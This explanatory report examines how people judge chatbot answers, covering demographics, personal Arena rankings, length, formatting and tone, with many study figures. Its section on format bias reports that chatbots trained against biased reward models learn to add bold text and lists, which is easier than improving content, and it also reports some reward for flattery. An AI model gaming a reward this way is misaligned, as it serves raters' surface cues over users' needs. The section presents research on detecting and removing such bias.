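Prolific found that demographics explain about 1% of the variation in how much participants write in their optional comments, which it treats as a measure of engagement. Its headline misleadingly applies that figure to how people judge. For the association between demographics and judging styles, it reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Both results suggest that age or ethnicity predicts little about an individual rater, but neither directly measures a preference for one kind of answer.

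Groups can still differ on average. In the earlier results from Petrova and colleagues on 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. When many models are nearly tied, small differences between groups can shift ranks this much, so demographics can still be almost useless for predicting one person's vote.

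#### Substance, flattery and length

Prolific also estimated which qualities of an answer are associated with winning. An LLM judge scored the conversations for substance (how well the model achieved the user's goal) and sycophancy (flattery). The results are odds ratios, which show how the odds of winning change when one model's advantage on a quality grows by one standard deviation. A value of 1 means no effect. The adjusted figures account for each model's overall strength, and the last column shows how an even contest would change based on these figures.

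| Quality | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio | A 50% chance of winning becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Prolific also measured "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery. These were about 2.5 times as common as wins by a less effective answer with the help of length or flattery. Prolific uses "taste" to mean good judgement of quality rather than personal preference.

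The odds ratios suggest that raters share a modest preference for answers that accomplish what the user wanted, as judged by a language model. They can't show whether raters are divided. If half the raters strongly preferred long answers and half strongly preferred short ones, the odds ratio for length would be close to 1, just as it would if nobody cared. The odds ratio of 0.96 for length therefore rules out a strong average preference, but raters could still be deeply split.

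### Personal rankings on Chatbot Arena

Some users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, vote often enough for researchers to attempt a personal ranking of the models for each of them. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) did this for 115 users with at least 25 votes each. These users had asked 59 different questions on average, and the dataset covers 20 models. The researchers then measured how well each personal ranking correlated with the overall one.

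The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo, the chess rating system that moves points from loser to winner after each match, but 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model on the same votes. The paper concludes that overall rankings fail to capture most users' preferences.

Before accepting this, it is worth asking what the correlations would be if every user had the same taste. With 59 votes and two models per vote, each of the 20 models appears about six times per user. A win rate from six even matches has a standard error of about 21 percentage points. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, an assumed but plausible figure. A user's observed win rates would then correlate with the true ones at:

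0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.59

For a user with the minimum of 25 votes, the result is 0.43. Most users probably fall between these cases, because a few very active ones raise the average (the busiest asked 380 questions). If the true spread were 10 points instead of 15, even 59 votes would give only 0.44. So noise alone could produce a correlation close to the Elo result. Private taste may still have contributed, but the 0.43 can't show that it did.

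The correlation of 0.04 under Bradley–Terry is harder to explain by noise in the votes, since the same votes gave 0.43 under Elo. With sparse data, a model that wins its only two matches can top a Bradley–Terry ranking, while Elo would move it only slightly above its starting score. But models that win all their few matches should still tend to be good, so a correlation near zero is surprising. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. However, users' tastes were the same under both methods, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 must come from the calculation.

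The confidence interval for the Elo result, 0.39 to 0.48, measures the precision of the average over users, which can be high even if every personal ranking is unreliable. A better check would be to split each user's votes in half, make a ranking from each half and compare the two. If a user's two rankings correlated no better with each other than with rankings made from half of another user's votes, there would be no sign of personal taste.

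Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' personal scores from the topics and writing style of their questions, with 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley–Terry than predicting the average for everyone. Pure noise wouldn't explain this improvement. However, they tested their predictors on only 18 users and chose the design by performance on those same users, so the improvement looks larger than it would be on new people. The link with topics may also reflect what users need, since someone who mostly asks about code may favour a model because it codes well.

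*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary economics paper, separates differences between users from differences between prompts more explicitly. It analyses votes from 2024 and 2025 on the same website, by then called LMArena, using a model in which preferences can vary with both. Tastes differed mainly over style, including readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. But preferences also changed a lot with the task. Complex language made answers more attractive in mathematics and coding, and less attractive in most requests for practical advice. Two LMArena users with the same taste may therefore vote differently because they asked different kinds of questions.

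### The experiment that would separate them

Prolific plans to have the same people judge the same comparisons twice. If they repeat only about two-thirds of their choices, Prolific's 66% accuracy in predicting choices may be close to the best any predictor could do. If they repeat 95%, most of the unexplained choices must reflect stable preferences that its measures miss.

A retest alone can't divide those stable preferences into shared and private taste. That also requires several people to judge the same answers, which HUMAINE's free choice of topics prevents. Having 50 people judge a fixed set of 100 pairs twice would take 10,000 votes, about a fifth of the decisive votes HUMAINE already has. But people would again be judging answers to someone else's question, so researchers would need to describe the user and the purpose of each request.

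## Length: thoroughness against brevity

Raters disagree about length more often than about any other question of style. In the example from Zhang and colleagues about choosing a necklace as a gift, one answer is a 356-word list and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. At 240 words a minute, the list takes about a minute and a half to read and the shorter reply about 13 seconds.

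A rater who prefers the long answer may value its coverage, since the list could raise a point the buyer hadn't thought of. Examples and explanations also make an answer look as if more work went into it. A rater who prefers the short answer may value speed, or may want the chatbot to pick out what matters. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) argues that unnecessary explanation and hedging on simple requests make answers harder to take in and more expensive to produce.

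A short answer doesn't always include the most useful advice, though. The six words "Match the metal they usually wear" would help a buyer more than 53 words on how tastes differ. Some raters who vote against the short necklace answer may object to its vagueness rather than its length.

People can also want both thoroughness and brevity. In a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants often scanned long answers for the relevant parts, but when asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive ones. In Prolific's HUMAINE study, users praised some models as thorough and complained that the same models wrote "a thesis every time".

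### How style control works

If voters on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, like long answers, a model can climb the ranking by writing more. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that started the site, introduced style control to estimate how much of a model's score comes from length and formatting.

The first step is to measure how the two answers in each vote differ in length, headers, list items and bold text. Length is counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference by the total:

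difference = (A − B) / (A + B)

Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. Counted in words instead of tokens, the necklace answers differ by 303 / 409, or 0.74. LMSYS then scales all the features so that one unit is one standard deviation across all votes.

The second step adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

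P(A wins) = logistic(r_A − r_B + c₁ × length + c₂ × headers + c₃ × lists + c₄ × bold)

The regression finds the model scores (r) and the style coefficients (c) that together best fit the votes. It can separate the two because a model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often when its answers are longer than usual, the length coefficient goes up. If it wins equally often at any length, the regression attributes its wins to its score.

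Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to an input of 0.41 to the logistic function. With a length coefficient of 0.24, length accounts for 0.24 of that input and the difference between the models' scores for the remaining 0.17. The model should therefore win about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

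### Arena's coefficients

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, repeated the analysis with emoji and tone added. The last column of the table gives the chance that an answer one standard deviation higher on a feature wins, when the models are equally strong and the answers otherwise match.

| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 | Chance of winning, 2025 |
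|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.0135 | 50.3% |
| Emoji | not included | −0.0039 | 49.9% |

A language model sorted the answers into five categories of tone. The coefficients were −0.0034 for very negative, −0.0428 for negative, −0.0258 for neutral, 0.0146 for positive and 0.0285 for very positive. Voters seem to have liked some cheerfulness, but length had by far the largest influence.

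The formatting coefficients are small partly because formatting overlaps with length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression that includes both features splits the effect between them. When LMSYS left length out of the 2024 regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

Controlling for style changed some models' Arena rankings considerably. In 2024, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Formatting mattered more than length for Claude 3 Opus, which rose to 8th when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone but only to 14th when it controlled for length alone. In 2025, when the controls also covered tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. The style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025.

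A controlled score isn't necessarily a better measure of quality. LMSYS points out that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and more accurate, in which case the length coefficient includes some of the effect of accuracy. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined this in *What Wins a Vote?*, using Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Controlling for length, formatting and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability any better. They recommend publishing both rankings.

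### Other votes that favour length

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes cast inside a chat application. Users occasionally see a second model's answer beside the one from the model they are already using. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. These figures do not control for model quality, so some of the gap may exist because stronger models wrote more.

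Scale AI controls for the absolute difference in tokens, so going from 20 to 40 tokens counts the same as going from 500 to 520. It also controls for formatting and loading time. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, which would be another case of users rewarding visible effort. It acknowledges, however, that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

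Raw win rates can exaggerate the effect of length. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors to a conference and a website voted on the results. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. But in a regression, the models themselves and their use of lists and bold text accounted for much of this advantage, and the length coefficient was only 0.169 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370).

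The agents then received the votes on their own models and three more days to train them. One model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its rating improved more than any other's, even after style control. At 61 tokens, many of its answers probably left out things people wanted. In the second round of voting, the length coefficient was 0.394, with an interval from 0.242 to 0.559.

### Why HUMAINE found no preference for length

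In HUMAINE, wordier answers were slightly less likely to win. The most likely reason this conflicts with Arena's result is that Arena counts tokens, while Prolific had a language model score how verbose each answer was. The model might give the 356-word necklace answer a low verbosity score if every item on the list seemed useful.

Prolific's other figures support this explanation. It reports that only about 15% of winners were the wordier answer. If verbosity were a word count, the shorter answer would have won about 85% of the time, and the odds ratio would be far below the reported 0.96. Most pairs must therefore have had equal or nearly equal verbosity scores. The scores also had almost no correlation with how well an answer achieved the user's goal (−0.02), which would be surprising for a word count, since adding information takes words. Prolific concludes that people reward complete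 answers and punish padding.

If so, the two results are compatible. Voters may favour longer answers because they contain more, and still dislike extra words that add nothing. But the extra content may not always be valuable. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, even when they were no safer.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues similarly divide an answer's appeal to LLM judges into "information mass", which grows with length, and "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length. None of the voting sites separates the two by showing people the same information at different lengths. A researcher could do this with the necklace question by cutting the long answer to 150 words while keeping every consideration on the list.

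The effects of style and length also vary by task. In August 2025, Arena reported in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it stopped applying style control to its search ranking by default. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found similar variation in the PRISM scores. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average. The advantage was larger for long prompts and for conversations about controversial topics.

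PRISM's answers came from late-2023 models and had a median length of 57 words, so a longer answer may often have supplied something missing. Newer chatbots usually write much more, and another hundred words may add little. But the date can't fully explain the conflict, because the votes in RSI Arena are from October 2026 and still favoured length. Some models in RSI Arena wrote very short answers, so the preference for length may depend on how much the shorter answer leaves out.

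Differences between users are harder to assess. About 89% of Scale AI's users had a college degree and their median age was 31, while HUMAINE recruits from the general population of the UK and the US. HUMAINE's participants also exchange at least three messages with each model before judging, whereas about 89% of the Compar:IA votes came after a single message. People may lose patience with long answers as a conversation goes on. Nobody has shown the same answers to these groups, so the effect of these differences on the results is unknown.

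### A positive average with a large minority

Even where longer answers win on average, many votes go to the shorter one. In RSI Arena's first round, the shorter answer won 28% of decisive votes. In Scale AI's data, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals still won about one time in five.

Arena's coefficient of 0.2381 gives the longer answer a 56% chance when it is one standard deviation longer. Every voter could have this same slight preference. But the result would also be 56% if 63% of voters chose the longer answer 73% of the time and the other 37% chose the shorter answer 73% of the time:

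0.63 × 0.73 + 0.37 × 0.27 = 0.56

More than a third of voters would then have a clear taste for brevity, and the coefficient would still be positive.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated how much people differ in the weight they give to length. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people have a negative weight, meaning that they tend to score shorter answers higher when the other measured features are equal. The estimate depends on the statistical model, since a method with fewer assumptions gave a range too wide to confirm any stable difference between people. The answers were also so short that few people had reason to complain about their length.

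The participants' written comments suggest that they do differ in the length they prefer. At least 7% asked for shorter answers at some point, and at least 24% asked for longer ones. These figures are minimums because the coding method missed most such requests. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores. Today's answers are longer, so the group that wants shorter ones could be much larger than 9%, but no comparable estimate exists for today's answers.

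### The side effects of asking for brevity

A developer could tell the chatbot to be concise, but this changes more than length. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on opening messages from real and everyday conversations, with and without an instruction such as "Please be concise". An LLM judge then chose which answer in each pair showed more of a given quality. If the instruction did not affect that quality, the answer written with it would win about half the time.

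Concise answers won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Answers from models told to be "efficient" were also usually shorter than the neutral ones, but they won 33.8% on helpfulness, so the wording of the instruction mattered too.

Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the expertise by asking Llama 3, one of the smaller models in the study, for answers that were both concise and expert. The win rate for expertise rose from 28% to 71%, but the win rate for concision fell from 81% to 48%, so the answers no longer seemed more concise than neutral ones. Adjusting the model's internal activations to make it sound more expert reduced the win rate for concision further, to 37%.

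The judge was a small language model, and LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so these figures may overstate how people would react. However, people in PRISM also rated longer answers as more factual and informative. Raters may therefore partly be mistaking length for expertise, although a longer answer can also give them more evidence of knowledge.

Short answers can also leave out things the user needs. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has a stored note that the user prefers short answers. The table compares answers without and with the note. Critical items are those the user needs to make a decision.

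| Model | Median words | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |

All three models cut optional material more heavily than critical material, so they were somewhat selective. Critical items were lost mostly because the answers were shorter, but Gemini and DeepSeek also left out slightly more of them than in answers of the same length written without the note. A rater comparing a short answer with a longer one may prefer the short one without noticing what is missing, and the vote would look like a taste for brevity.

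## Headers, bullet lists and bold text

Layout often varies with an answer's length, but it is also a separate choice. Chatbots usually lay out their answers with markdown, plain-text marks that a chat window displays as formatting. A number sign starts a header, a hyphen starts a bullet point, and two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold.

Suppose a user asks where to keep a loaf of bread. A chatbot could answer in prose:

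> If you will finish the loaf within three days, you can leave it on the counter. Otherwise it's better to freeze it, sliced first so that you can toast one piece at a time. The fridge slows mould but makes bread go stale faster, so it's only worth using if the freezer is full.

It could also answer with a list:

> - **Counter:** up to three days
> - **Fridge:** slows mould, but bread goes stale faster
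> - **Freezer:** best for longer storage; slice the loaf first

The list makes it easy to compare the three places to store bread and to find the advice about the fridge. But only the prose explains why to slice the loaf and when the fridge is worth using. A list of full sentences could include these explanations, though they are easy to leave out because each entry looks complete without them.

### Reader studies of lists and prose

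Lists seem to help people find and remember separate points. Seki's *Using Lists to Improve Text Access* describes two experiments on how to present a list within a text. Readers recalled more when each item stood apart on the page than when the items ran together. The separate layout also let them reread particular points. But readers sometimes remember less of the text around a bulleted list.

In *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024) compared bullet points with a story. They asked 1,309 people in the UK whether they would license a fictional drug. One group read the facts about the drug as bullet points, and the other read the same facts in a first-person account of someone looking into it for a friend with the disease.

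| Measure | Bullet points | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled, out of 10 | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Comprehension with the text in view, out of 5 | 3.01 | 3.06 |
| Readers' rating of their own understanding | 4.84 | 5.08 |
| Engagement, on a seven-point scale | 4.48 | 4.65 |
| Average reading time, in minutes | 2.31 | 3.63 |

The difference in comprehension was not statistically significant, and the other differences were small, except for reading time. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the story would have better recall only about 53% of the time. The story took about 80 seconds longer to read on average, but reading times varied so much that a few very slow readers may account for part of the gap.

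The two versions differed in more than layout. The story had characters and a sequence of events, and some of its wording was clearer. The bullet points mentioned a "significant difference in the risk of blindness", which at least one participant didn't understand, while the story listed blindness among the serious side effects. Readers of the story were less willing to license the drug, and Freeman and colleagues suspect the difference in wording was one reason. Most chatbot prose isn't a story, so the small advantages in the table may not carry over to an answer about bread.

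Some readers need lists more than others. *Limit paragraph size. Use bullets and short lists*, guidance from the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion, warns that web users with limited literacy may skip dense text on a screen of any size. It counts paragraphs of more than three lines as a risk. In *Modifications to consent documentation with adults with communication disorders following brain injury*, participants commonly found that bullet points made information more "straightforward". One said he had only skimmed a one-page version because it contained so much. If these readers vote for a list, it may be because they can't easily use dense text.

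### Whether to format, and how to divide the material

Raters can also agree that an answer needs headings or a list but disagree about how to arrange it. Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement in their diverging pairs. In the pair about Chongqing and Chengdu hot pots, one answer is arranged by attribute and the other by city. Both are heavily formatted, so a rater who generally likes formatting has little reason to prefer either.

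The list by attribute puts the two broths side by side, which suits a question about differences. The headings by city give a fuller picture of each dish, which would suit someone travelling to Chengdu who wants to know what to expect. A table with a column for each city and a row for each attribute could serve both purposes if the entries were short. The raters would disagree less if they knew why the user was asking.

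Zhang and colleagues' "format" category covers both disputes, so its share of the diverging pairs doesn't show how many raters objected to formatting itself. Statistical controls can't show this either, because they only count headers and list items. Two answers with five headers each get the same header count, even if one is arranged by city and the other by attribute.

### What circumstances decide

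Some layout disputes have a practical answer. If a user pastes a list with bold labels into a plain-text email, the labels may appear with asterisks around them. A voice assistant can't show a header, and a wide table may not fit on a phone. Numbered steps suit a recipe better than a letter of condolence. Two raters with the same taste may disagree because they picture different uses for an answer.

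Switching off markdown won't satisfy everyone who dislikes formatted answers. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) describes developers' complaints that chatbots answer casual questions with bullet points and add bold headings nobody requested. It argues that the same habit produces em dashes, stock transitions and colons before lists in chatbots' prose. If so, an answer in plain text can still read like a list without the bullets.

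The effect of formatting also depends on the task. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed the French votes on Compar:IA and estimated that when an answer's lead in bold text grew by one standard deviation, its odds of winning rose by 39% for requests for advice, 35% for summaries and 15% for writing tasks. For translations, the odds fell by an estimated 12%, though the data were also consistent with no effect. Code blocks, which set text apart as computer code, helped answers to coding requests but hurt answers to writing requests. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted prompts with untested keyword rules, and about a third of the prompts fitted no category.

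Across all tasks, formatting matters less after controlling for other features of the answer. The table shows the change in the odds of winning for each feature. All the estimates control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting controlled | With length and language also controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
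| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

An 11% rise in the odds turns an even contest into one of about 53 to 47. The final estimate for lists is not statistically different from zero. These features usually occur together, so Zilinskas and colleagues warn against treating any of the figures as the effect of one feature alone.

Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations. With only formatting controlled, its effect on the odds was 30% when people voted after one message and 7% when they voted after several. Bold text may make a good first impression that fades as people use the answers. However, people who chose to continue may have had different needs from those who voted after one message.

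As with length, the average effect of bold text could hide a sizeable group with the opposite taste. The Compar:IA data don't identify users, so nobody can check whether the same people keep voting against bold text. Researchers retesting people's taste in layout would also have to keep the task, the screen and the display of formatting marks the same, which none of these studies did.

### The format-bias experiments

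Even a slight preference for formatting can become a strong one in a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *From Lists to Emojis*, using models from 2023 and 2024. They first examined 49,865 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones, and lists appeared in 38.8% and 31.7% respectively. Answers with bold text therefore won about 63% of the time, and answers with lists about 55%. Winning answers were also about 32 words longer on average, so formatting may not have been the reason they won.

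Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took answers that contained a given kind of formatting and made otherwise identical copies without it. They made 200 such pairs for each kind of formatting and had GPT-4 and six other models judge them. The table shows how often each judge preferred the formatted version, with ties counted as half a win.

| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
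| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

Most of the judges strongly favoured bold text, but their preferences on emoji varied widely. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. It had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists, so reducing some biases can make another worse.

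No people judged these matched pairs, so the experiment has no human win rate to compare with GPT-4's 89.5%. The researchers treat 50% as the unbiased result, which would be right if formatting had no value, but bold text can help a reader find the important part of an answer. If people preferred the bold version 60% of the time because it was easier to use, a reward model that preferred it 50% of the time would underrate useful formatting.

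A win rate also doesn't show how much formatting matters relative to other qualities. A reward model that added a tiny bonus for bold text would choose the bold version in every matched pair, yet the bonus would rarely outweigh a difference in content. But Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found cases in which formatting changed GPT-4's choice between different answers. In one case, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers were correct, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous one until the researchers added bold text to the other.

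#### How a little biased data goes a long way

The researchers then deliberately created a format bias. They took pairs that GPT-4 had scored, removed every example containing bold text or lists, and added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one was always labelled as better. A reward model trained without the added pairs chose bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0% of the time. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most, the figures rose to 88.0% for bold text and 77.5% for lists. Even 0.14% raised the figure for lists to 71.5%.

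So few pairs can have such a large effect because only formatting could explain their labels. The rest of the data also contained no formatted answers that lost, so nothing in it contradicted them. In ordinary data some formatted answers lose, so a few hundred biased pairs might have less influence there.

Chatbots trained with these reward models then used more formatting, which is much easier to add than better content. Even the reward model trained on the cleaned data had this effect. The effect was stronger when the chatbot kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. After one round with 20,000 prompts, such a chatbot was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single batch, and further rounds increased the bias.

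### Removing format bias from reward models

The simplest remedy is to delete every training pair that contains bold text or lists. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tried this, the reward model's win rates for formatted answers fell to about 50%. But they had to discard 57% of their data, and the model became worse at judging other qualities.

Their alternative was a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. Training penalised any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items, so that the effect of formatting went into the formatting score. The win rate fell from 89.0% to 50.5% for bold text and from 92.5% to 53.0% for lists, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also brought both rates close to 50%, using a different training method.

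The more recent *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can reduce the bias without retraining the reward model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain text, and looked for features that were consistently more active for the markdown version. One responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text. The researchers then set the ten strongest features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

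*Patterning in Practice* (2026) tests the method on RM-Bench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Each answer is written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. The better answer has the richer style in the easy comparisons, and the worse answer has it in the hard ones. The table shows average accuracy for six reward models.

| Comparison | Answer with the richer style | Before | After |
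|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The better one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | The worse one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The reward models scored below chance on the hard comparisons before the change and slightly above chance after it. Accuracy on the easy comparisons fell because formatting no longer helped identify the better answer. A gap of nearly 30 points remained, though some of it probably comes from length. In two of the three kinds of hard comparison, the better answer is short and the worse one is detailed, so removing a preference for markdown can't fully close the gap.

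The models process text in a long series of layers, and Sun and colleagues found most of the formatting features in layers 1 to 3. They conclude that reward models detect formatting early, as a surface property of the text. But they searched only the first ten layers, because their sparse autoencoders worked poorly after that. Later layers may also contain features that respond to formatting, perhaps combined with judgements about clarity.

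One of their results suggests this is a real possibility. When they took the features found in one reward model and removed them from another, Tulu, its accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%. But its accuracy on the easy ones fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and its overall accuracy dropped by 6.5 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu may have been using some of the same features to judge whether an answer was clear and well organised.

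Methods for finding format bias have a similar limitation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold text by counting double asterisks, which doesn't distinguish an answer that bolds one safety warning from one that bolds a phrase for no reason.

*BiasReducer* (2026) includes human preferences in its tests by using Arena votes in which the voter chose the shorter of two answers. The longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. These votes test whether a reward model can recognise when someone prefers a shorter, often plainer answer. A model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the test doesn't measure whether a model also recognises when people prefer a longer one.

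### When a layout dispute is about taste

A layout is more useful if it helps people find a fact faster, remember more or make fewer mistakes. Researchers could test the two bread answers by giving each to a different group and asking where to store a loaf they plan to eat next week. If the list led to quicker and equally accurate answers, it would be the more useful layout for that task. Someone who still preferred the prose would be expressing a taste.

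Asking people which layout is clearer doesn't reliably show which one they understand better. In Freeman and colleagues' study, readers of the story thought they understood the text better but did no better on the comprehension questions. The most useful layout can also vary from person to person. A rater with limited literacy may choose lists every time, and a retest would make this look like a stable private preference even though it reflects a practical need.

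Real pairs of answers often mix usefulness, taste and content. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks for the fastest way to become an electrician in the US. The better answer recommends, in plain sentences, a high school diploma, an apprenticeship of four to five years and a licensing exam. The worse one is a long numbered list that suggests considering a degree in electrical engineering. A vote for the list could come from someone who likes lists or from someone who doesn't know that the degree is unnecessary. To separate the two, researchers could also write the better advice as a numbered list, which would suit it because the steps happen in order, and ask raters to compare the two versions.

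## Formality, warmth and humour

Two answers can have the same content, length and layout but differ in tone. Suppose a user writes, "My sourdough didn't rise. What went wrong?" The table shows the same advice in three tones.

| Tone | Answer |
|---|---|
| Formal | The most probable cause is an inactive starter. Feed it twice a day until it doubles in volume within six hours. |
| Warm | What a shame, after all that waiting! Your starter probably wasn't active enough. Feed it twice a day until it doubles within six hours, and then have another go. |
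| Humorous | Your starter was probably asleep on the job. Feed it twice a day until it can double within six hours, then put it back to work. |

The warm, formal and joking answers should all help with the next loaf. One rater may like the warm answer because it acknowledges the disappointment, while another finds sympathy from a computer program insincere. The formal answer may seem professional or stiff, and the joke may amuse one rater and irritate another.

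### Choosing a level of formality

A vote between two answers shows which tone a rater prefers, but the rater may have wanted something in between. For *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024), Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues gave 327 US employees of a large technology company a chatbot with sliders to set its formality, empathy, humour and two other traits.

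Each slider ran from 1 to 5. For formality, 1 meant slang and relaxed grammar, 3 meant standard vocabulary and proper sentences, and 5 meant complex sentences and highly sophisticated words. Participants chose settings for seven uses of a chatbot and spent an average of 4.4 minutes on each.

The average setting for formality was 2.58. Participants wanted the most formality in customer service (2.89) and coding (2.79), and less in conversations about wellbeing (2.39) and gaming (2.10). One participant compared the professionalism they expected to that of an accountant, lawyer or doctor. Another objected to "formality fluff" outside business. A third said that too much formality made answers wordy and less clear, so some people who vote against a formal answer may be objecting to its length.

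Choices varied more between people than the averages varied between tasks. The standard errors of these averages are 0.06 or 0.07, which with 327 participants implies a standard deviation between people of about 1.1 to 1.3 points. The averages for customer service and gaming differ by only 0.79 points. If the choices for customer service roughly followed a bell curve, about three people in ten chose 4 or 5, nearly four in ten chose 1 or 2, and three in ten chose the middle setting.

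Age, gender and job role didn't explain the spread in formality. Some of it is probably taste, but participants may also have imagined different customer service problems or placed the slider carelessly. Each person took part only once, so nobody knows whether they would choose the same settings a month later. The chatbot couldn't solve real problems, and a customer with a missing parcel might care less about its formality than a participant testing a slider.

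In the 2021 study *Chatbots language design*, participants rated parallel answers in different registers, all presented as coming from a chatbot for tourists. Register affected how appropriate and credible they found the answers, as well as their overall experience. A developer could therefore make the same advice more or less believable by changing how formal it sounds.

Someone's preferred register may change as they get to know a chatbot, which isn't necessarily a sign of inconsistency. In interviews for *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots* (2020), several people said that very positive replies from someone they barely knew would feel awkward. They expected a chatbot to respect their boundaries at first and gradually adapt to their style. One participant thought greetings such as "Bonjour" were important, while another liked the idea of an online friend. A retest after a month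 of use might find that some people want less formality than before.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, test how well AI assistants remember users' preferences on tone and 13 other aspects of how an assistant deals with its user. They record each preference separately for work and personal life, and the two differ in 18 of 56 cases. But they based their four simulated users on television characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, so this proportion may not hold for real people.

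### How far people agree on what is funny

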